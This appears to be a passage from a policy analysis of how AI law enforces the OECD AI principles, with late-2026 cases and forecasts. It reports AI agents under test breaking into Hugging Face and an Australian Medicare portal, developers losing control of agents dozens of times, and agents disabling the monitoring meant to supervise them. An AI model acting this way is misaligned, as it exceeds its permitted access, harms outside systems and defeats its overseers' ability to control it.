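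*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the Commission may be preparing to test its broad reading of the act.

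OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August. EU law generally doesn't allow retroactive penalties, so the Commission might have to base a fine on failures that continued after that date or on a misleading reply. The unit responsible also had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

Even a successful investigation may not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company ordered to withdraw a model could reply that it had already shut it down and was using another. He suggested that regulators specify which precautions they expect, such as restricting internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents, so the AI Office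 could start by checking whether they made those reassessments.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

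The suit relies on two laws much older than the state's AI legislation. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The state is also seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, while the frontier AI act allows up to $1 million per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two entities would together owe at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI.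 But the court could instead count misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, in a case about pelvic implants.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would work with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic and Google support his point that the problem is widespread, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public.

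A false statement in a voluntary Hiroshima report could also, in principle, lead to a deception case like the FTC's over broken privacy promises, so the reports may have some legal value even though the OECD does not check them. But as with privacy promises, a cautious lawyer might respond to that risk by advising a company to report less or not at all.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

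It is hard to find a law that clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government sooner. Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. That duty falls on the breached organisation, not on the one responsible for the intrusion. An agency can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and the rule doesn't apply if the breach involves no personal information.

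The foreign AI laws would not have filled the gap. California's act covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury, and developers send their reports to a state emergency office. The EU requires developers to inform the AI Office and, where appropriate, European national authorities. Neither law requires a developer to warn a government elsewhere that its agent has entered that government's systems. Criminal hacking laws are also a poor substitute, because they generally apply only when a person intended the unauthorised access.

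Australia accepted the OECD's AI principles, including the one on accountability, in 2019. In December 2025 its government decided to rely mainly on existing laws rather than pass a general AI act. The Medicare case exposed an enforcement gap in that approach, because no rule clearly required the developer to report. By November 2026 the government was planning stricter regulation.

### Gaps for four principles

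The table shows the law in early December 2026 on four of the things the OECD recommendation asks for. Korea is the Asian example because its AI Basic Act imposes duties on all four. The American entries leave out duties that apply only to government agencies.

| Principle | Jurisdiction | Binding duty | Who can punish a breach | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that people are dealing with AI | EU | Yes, since August 2026 | Mainly national authorities; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No known fine |
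| | United States | No general federal duty; California has one for companion chatbots | In California, people whom a breach harms can sue | No known award |
| | Korea | Yes, for generative and high-impact AI | Science ministry; up to 30 million won | Fines suspended for at least the first year |
| Ability to override or shut down | EU | For high-risk systems from December 2027 | National authorities, once the duty starts | None possible yet |
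| | United States | No general duty | Nobody | None |
| | Korea | Human supervision of high-impact AI, but no explicit stop function | Ministry can order changes and fine a company that disobeys | Fines suspended |
| Traceability of data and decisions | EU | Documentation of general-purpose models since August 2025; automatic logs for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Commission for models; national authorities for most systems | No known fine |
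| | United States | California requires summaries of the data used to train generative AI | The Californian law sets no penalty of its own | No known penalty |
| | Korea | Providers of high-impact AI must keep records of their safety measures | Ministry, through orders and then fines | Fines suspended |
| Risk management | EU | Most capable models since August 2025; high-risk systems from December 2027 | Commission for models; national authorities for most systems | Requests for information; investigations planned |
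| | United States | California requires large frontier developers to publish a plan and follow it | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty under the act; suit against OpenAI seeks penalties under an older law |
| | Korea | High-impact AI and the largest models | Ministry, through orders and then fines | Fines suspended |

Disclosure is the easiest of these duties to check from outside, because a customer can see whether a company has labelled its chatbot. Traceability is much harder to check, because a summary of training data doesn't explain why an agent entered a particular computer, and the developer usually holds the records that would. OpenAI had disclosed 27 of the 80 incidents, and the rest became known only after the attorney general opened an investigation and served a subpoena.

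The largest gap concerns the ability to override or shut down a system. The EU's requirement for a stop button will cover uses such as recruitment and public benefits, so it probably would not have applied to agents in a laboratory test even if it had been in force. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The frontier AI act he signed in 2025 contains no such requirement. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable the monitoring meant to supervise them.

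## What the earlier record predicts for the AI principles

Governments may yet close the gaps in AI law, as many did for privacy over several decades. The OECD encouraged people to expect this when it adopted the AI principles, and several people outside the organisation used the history of the privacy guidelines to argue for or against the new principles. Enough time has now passed to check their predictions.

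### Predictions from 2018 to 2020

The OECD acknowledged in May 2019 that its AI principles were not binding but said its earlier principles had "proved highly influential", in an announcement reproduced in CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*. Its first example was the privacy guidelines, which it said underlie many laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, made the same argument and added that trade agreements refer to the guidelines.

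This prediction has been about half right. Legislators took up the AI recommendation faster than the privacy guidelines, but most copied its definition of an AI system and took the legal duties in their laws from other sources.

Marc Rotenberg of EPIC drew the comparison before the AI principles existed. In a talk at the OECD in Paris, *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, Rotenberg (2018) called the privacy guidelines the "most enduring example" of a framework that served both economic development and rights, and asked for AI guidelines "at the outset". Nine days after the Council adopted the AI principles, EPIC (2019) urged the American standards institute NIST to begin implementing them, and EPIC (2020) later made the same request to the Senate Commerce Committee. These were requests more than forecasts, and the government met them only in part. NIST used an OECD classification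 in its voluntary framework and Congress copied the OECD's definition, but federal law still places no general duty on companies to follow the principles.

EPIC also tried to use the principles as a legal standard without waiting for Congress. It complained to the FTC that HireVue's automated assessments of job applicants fell short of "baseline standards" that included the OECD text. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments, but the FTC brought no public case, so the complaint did not change the principles' legal status.

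Roger Clarke (2019), an Australian privacy consultant and academic, drew the opposite lesson from the same history. Four days after the OECD adopted its text, he compared it with 50 principles he had collected from other publications and found at least a partial counterpart for only 20. The ethics guidelines that the European Commission's experts had published in April covered 37. He concluded that the OECD had "again ceded dominance to the EU", as he thought it had in privacy.

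Clarke was right about who would write the binding rules, but his scores don't explain why. The European ethics guidelines were no more binding than the OECD principles, and the EU took its method for high-risk AI from product safety law. He also predicted that countries relying on the OECD text would keep applying AI irresponsibly, but nobody has measured this well enough to confirm it.

The optimists also overrated the precedent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the eight privacy principles as "the common ancestor of nearly every subsequent statute". But *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) cites the political scientist Colin Bennett's view that countries unsurprisingly developed similar principles. If many privacy statutes would have existed anyway, their number is a poor guide to what an OECD recommendation can achieve.

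### How fast governments have legislated

AI laws have come sooner after the OECD's AI principles than privacy laws did after its privacy guidelines. The table gives the time until each law was adopted and the time until it bound ordinary companies. The second is the better comparison because most of the AI principles concern companies.

| Law | Years from the OECD text to adoption | Years until it bound ordinary companies |
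|---|---|---|
| Australia's Privacy Act, 1988 | 8 | 21 |
| EU data protection directive, 1995 | 15 | 18, when national laws were due |
| Canada's private-sector act, 2000 | 20 | 21 for some industries, 24 for most |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2021 | 2 | It doesn't bind them |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 5 | 6 for the first bans, 8 for most high-risk uses |
| Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 | 5 | 7 |
| Japan's AI act, 2025 | 6 | 6, with only a general duty to co-operate |
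| California's frontier AI act, 2025 | 6 | 7, for large developers only |

The Council adopted the privacy guidelines after nine members had already legislated, but it adopted the AI principles before any country had a general AI statute. The time from adoption to legislation is therefore measured from different stages of the debate, and the comparison does not show that OECD recommendations now become law three times as fast. Legislators in 2019 could also build on the GDPR and on regulators with experience of fining technology companies. In 1980 several countries had privacy regulators, but there was no comparable EU law.

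The AI intervals also measure how soon governments legislated on AI rather than how long the OECD text took to have an effect. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, about as quickly as Japan, although Vietnam had not accepted the OECD recommendation by 2024.

A list of statutes also leaves out countries that have not yet legislated. The United States has gone 46 years without a general privacy law, so any average delay based only on countries that legislated will be too short. By the end of 2025, Korea and Japan were the only OECD members outside the EU with a general AI act. Canada had proposed one in the same bill as its privacy reform, but the bill lapsed in January 2025.

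### The earlier case each principle resembles

Two conditions best explain which earlier recommendations became law: a duty specific enough to enact, and pressure from a government with a large market. The table is based mainly on the first, because it varies more from one AI principle to another.

| Clause in the AI recommendation | Closest earlier case | What that case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI; giving them enough information to challenge a result | Privacy: openness and individual participation | Duties in many countries, with very uneven penalties |
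| Risk management and traceability | Security: risk assessment and security management | Binding rules whose details come from standards bodies and the EU |
| Safety and security throughout a system's life | Security: design and implementation | Product law, after a long delay |
| Explaining a result "where feasible and useful"; overriding a system "as appropriate"; protecting the integrity of information "where technically feasible" | Cryptography: lawful access | National laws that differ, passed for domestic reasons |
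| Human rights, fairness and democratic values | Security: ethics and democracy | Protection through older laws; technical standards mostly leave the subject out |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | None | Public spending, not duties |

Wording can't settle all of these matches. In the OECD text, the phrase "appropriate to the context" also covers the clause on telling people about AI, so that clause is qualified too. The recommendation attaches such a phrase to nearly every practical measure it asks of companies, but not to growth or human rights, which are the hardest principles to breach. Clarke objected that "consistent with the state of art" absolves an organisation whenever its technology is inadequate.

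The qualifiers matter more for some measures than for others. Any company can label a chatbot, so a legislator can delete "appropriate to the context" and lose nothing. But it may be impossible to explain accurately and clearly why a large model produced a particular answer, so a law that required such explanations without the qualifier "where feasible" might be impossible to follow.

The match with cryptography is also looser than the others. The 1997 guidelines said that governments "may" allow access to encrypted data, while the AI recommendation says that mechanisms for overriding a system "should" exist. But in both cases each government decides how much is enough, so it is hard to accuse any of them of breaking a commitment. The comparison is consistent with governments passing laws for their own reasons. Britain and Australia passed strict laws on access to encrypted data because their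 police wanted them, and the EU has adopted a stop-button requirement for high-risk AI without relying on the OECD's clause.

Risk management has the strongest support in existing rules. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, matched 74 types of requirement in AI regulation around the world to the OECD's principles, and 32% of the requirements they found related to accountability, which includes risk management. This share shows what regulators care about but doesn't show where they got their ideas. It rose in May 2024 because the OECD moved its paragraph on risk from the safety principle to the accountability principle.

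Privacy law already covers parts of some of the AI principles. The OECD has published a report mapping the privacy guidelines onto the AI principles, partly because specialists in the two fields often work separately. If a fraud-detection program wrongly flags a tenant, privacy law may give her the right to see and correct her data long before an AI law gives her the right to an explanation.

The second condition, market pressure, is weaker for AI than it was for privacy. The EU had to care about the law in other countries because personal data leaves Europe for them. But it can regulate AI products when companies sell them in Europe, whatever the law in the companies' own countries. The incidents of 2026 are an exception, because agents under test in one country can break into computers in another without anyone selling anything. Governments can now be harmed when other countries don't control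 such tests. But Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent breached, has much less power over American developers than the EU does.

### Six differences that could upset the comparison

AI is changing much faster than data processing did after 1980. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites OECD figures that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. In StateScoop's *Has generative AI made our best privacy principles obsolete?*, a guest contributor calls the AI principles "almost comically hesitant" beside the privacy guidelines, and attributes the hesitancy to AI changing so fast that any specific rule would quickly become obsolete.

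The speed of change can't be the whole explanation, since the EU wrote detailed rules for the same technology within five years. Speed still caused the EU trouble. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the standards for high-risk systems were so late that the EU postponed the duties for those systems. Rapid change gives legislators reasons both to act and to wait. It probably favours laws that require a process, such as risk management, over laws that fix a technical limit.

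The StateScoop contributor also argues that generative AI is undermining the privacy principles. Developers collect enormous amounts of data first and find uses for it later, which is hard to reconcile with specifying a purpose in advance. A model may also absorb personal data in a form that is hard to delete. If this is right, even a principle with 45 years of law behind it can lose much of its effect. But regulators haven't given up on the old principles. In September 2024 the Dutch privacy authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from internet photographs, €30.5 million.

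A handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, whereas privacy regulators oversee millions of organisations. This makes supervision easier, because a small office can know every company it oversees. It also makes the industry more effective at opposing regulation. Software companies did more than anyone to defeat key escrow, and Apple responded to Britain's secret order by withdrawing its encrypted storage from British users. AI developers could withdraw models in the same way. The small number of developers doesn't make it easier to supervise the principles on fairness and explanation, which also apply to the thousands of banks, employers and housing offices that use AI.

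Rivalry between states is the difference most likely to slow AI law down. A government that thinks safety rules will hold back its own developers has a reason not to go first, as governments had with bribery. But rivalry also helped to produce the bribery treaty, because the United States wanted its competitors bound too, and the treaty took effect only once enough large exporters had joined. A similar bargain on AI would need China, which is neither an OECD member nor an adherent of the AI principles. A training run would also be harder for inspectors to check than a criminal code.

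The direction of American policy is uncertain. The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws, but proposals in Congress to do so now include federal duties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little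 about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, senators were negotiating a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would give developers a duty of care and override state laws. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. After Democratic gains in the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and closer ties with Europe are possible. The companies want a single national rule, which gives supporters of regulation something to offer in return for regulation. The same bargain was available in 2022 and 2024, but Congress passed no general privacy law.

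Privacy law developed largely in response to scandals, such as the intrusion into California's payroll records and Snowden's disclosures. That works when society can recover from the first scandal, but some harm from AI may be impossible to undo. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé write that governments must therefore either act on limited evidence or wait for proof that may come too late.

Fear of irreversible harm can also lead governments to legislate earlier. California legislated on catastrophic risk before any catastrophe had happened, which has no real parallel in the history of privacy law. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé propose that governments reduce society's vulnerabilities and limit how far damage can spread, since they can do both without estimating how likely the damage is. Much of what they propose is closer to the response and reassessment principles in the OECD's 2002 security guidelines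 than to anything in its AI recommendation.

The EU adopted a binding AI law within five years of the OECD's AI principles, compared with 15 years for privacy. Other countries can copy it now, as they copied the privacy directive, and Korea's act and Brazil's bill already resemble the AI law. This should speed up legislation but leave the OECD with less of the credit. However, the EU postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems in 2026, which gave other governments a good excuse to delay too and see whether the rules work.

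### Seven forecasts

The probabilities below are the author's judgement, informed by the earlier cases but not calculated from them. If they are sound, about five of the seven forecasts should come true. One failed forecast would not show that a probability of 70% was wrong, but failures among the forecasts at 80% or above would suggest that the probabilities were poorly judged.

| Forecast | Probability | Basis in the record | What would prove it wrong |
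|---|---|---|---|
| Between now and 31 December 2028, at least one more OECD member outside the EU enacts a general AI law with duties for companies | 70% | Korea and Japan legislated within six years; privacy laws kept spreading for decades | None of the 12 countries listed below does so |
| Congress enacts no general AI law with federal penalties for developers who breach safety duties before 1 January 2029 | 65% | No general privacy law in 46 years; repeated disputes about overriding the states | Such a bill becomes law |
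| Neither the EU nor any OECD government makes access to its market depend on an official assessment of another country's AI law before 1 January 2031 | 90% | Adequacy concerned data leaving Europe; AI laws apply to products coming in | One of them adopts such a rule |
| By 31 December 2029, an authority or court in the EU or an OECD country imposes a penalty of at least €10 million under an AI-specific law | 70% | The pace of earlier European enforcement | Nobody announces such a penalty by then; a later reduction on appeal doesn't count |
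| No OECD country or the EU expressly requires developers to be able to shut down models during internal tests before 1 January 2029 | 75% | The "as appropriate" clause; California's veto in 2024 | A national or EU law contains that requirement |
| On 31 December 2028, the OECD is still publishing companies' Hiroshima reports without verifying them | 80% | Nobody checked the American endorsements of the 1980s; OECD reviews rely on self-reporting | The OECD or an auditor it recognises checks the answers, or the scheme closes |
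| By 31 December 2029, the Council revises the AI recommendation again and keeps it in force | 75% | Two revisions by 2024; a report due by May 2029 | The text is unchanged, or the Council replaces it |

The forecast on further statutes covers Australia, Britain, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United States. It leaves out Norway and Iceland, which normally adopt EU market rules. Two members of the wider group, Korea and Japan, passed laws in the 6.6 years to the end of 2025. If countries kept passing laws at that average rate, independently of one another, the chance of at least one in the next two years or so would be about 47%. The forecast is higher than that because both laws came towards the end of the period, Australia is planning stricter rules, and the break-ins of 2026 have given every government a reason to act.

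The forecast for the United States is the least certain. The incidents of 2026 affected companies and government agencies directly, and no privacy scandal ever produced a Senate draft bill that would create a power to keep a product off the market. But a bill still has to pass both chambers and go to a president who has ordered his officials to fight state AI rules.

A trade condition would be the most effective way to spread AI law. The privacy guidelines grew out of a worry about trade. *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) quotes Michael Kirby's recollection that the OECD feared European privacy rules "might potentially erect legal and economic barriers". Existing trade agreements put little pressure on countries to adopt AI law. The OECD lists several that mention AI, including the 2020 Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore,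 but they aim to promote responsible use and co-operation. Even the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which names the OECD's privacy guidelines, says only that the three governments should take such texts into account.

The closest equivalent to adequacy for AI was a US rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, sorting countries into tiers that determined how many advanced AI chips they could buy, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The tiers were based on security and alliances, not on whether a country had a good AI law. An agreement to accept another country's test certificates would not count as a trade condition either, because it would apply to individual products.

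The forecast date for a large penalty is based mainly on how quickly the Commission has acted under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which makes it the supervisor of the biggest online platforms. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. If it opens cases against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter and works at the same speed, a fine would come around the end of 2028. The forecast adds a year, to 2029, because the AI Office is small and the Commission may first have to establish that the AI Act covers research. A fine could come sooner, since France fined Google only eight months after the GDPR took effect. A penalty in California's suit against OpenAI would not count, because the state is suing under older laws.

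A shutdown requirement directly tests the comparison with cryptography. If several countries adopt similar requirements in the next two years, the qualifier "as appropriate" mattered less than the comparison implies. The forecast on company reports could come true even if Congress or the EU orders real audits, because they could do so under their own laws and leave the OECD's scheme unchanged.

The earlier cases support different predictions about what the OECD will do with the text of its AI principles. The Council took 33 years to revise the privacy guidelines and has never revised the cryptography guidelines, but it replaced its security texts after ten, 13 and seven years. The AI recommendation has changed more often than any of them, and the Council last revised it at the same meeting that received the five-year report. The next report could lead to another revision in 2029, particularly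 as the present text never mentions AI agents. The main risk to this forecast is that the report will be late, since the committee approved its 2021 privacy report 32 months after the deadline. The Council is less likely to replace the principles than to revise them, because the OECD has built a policy database, an index and its due diligence guidance around them.
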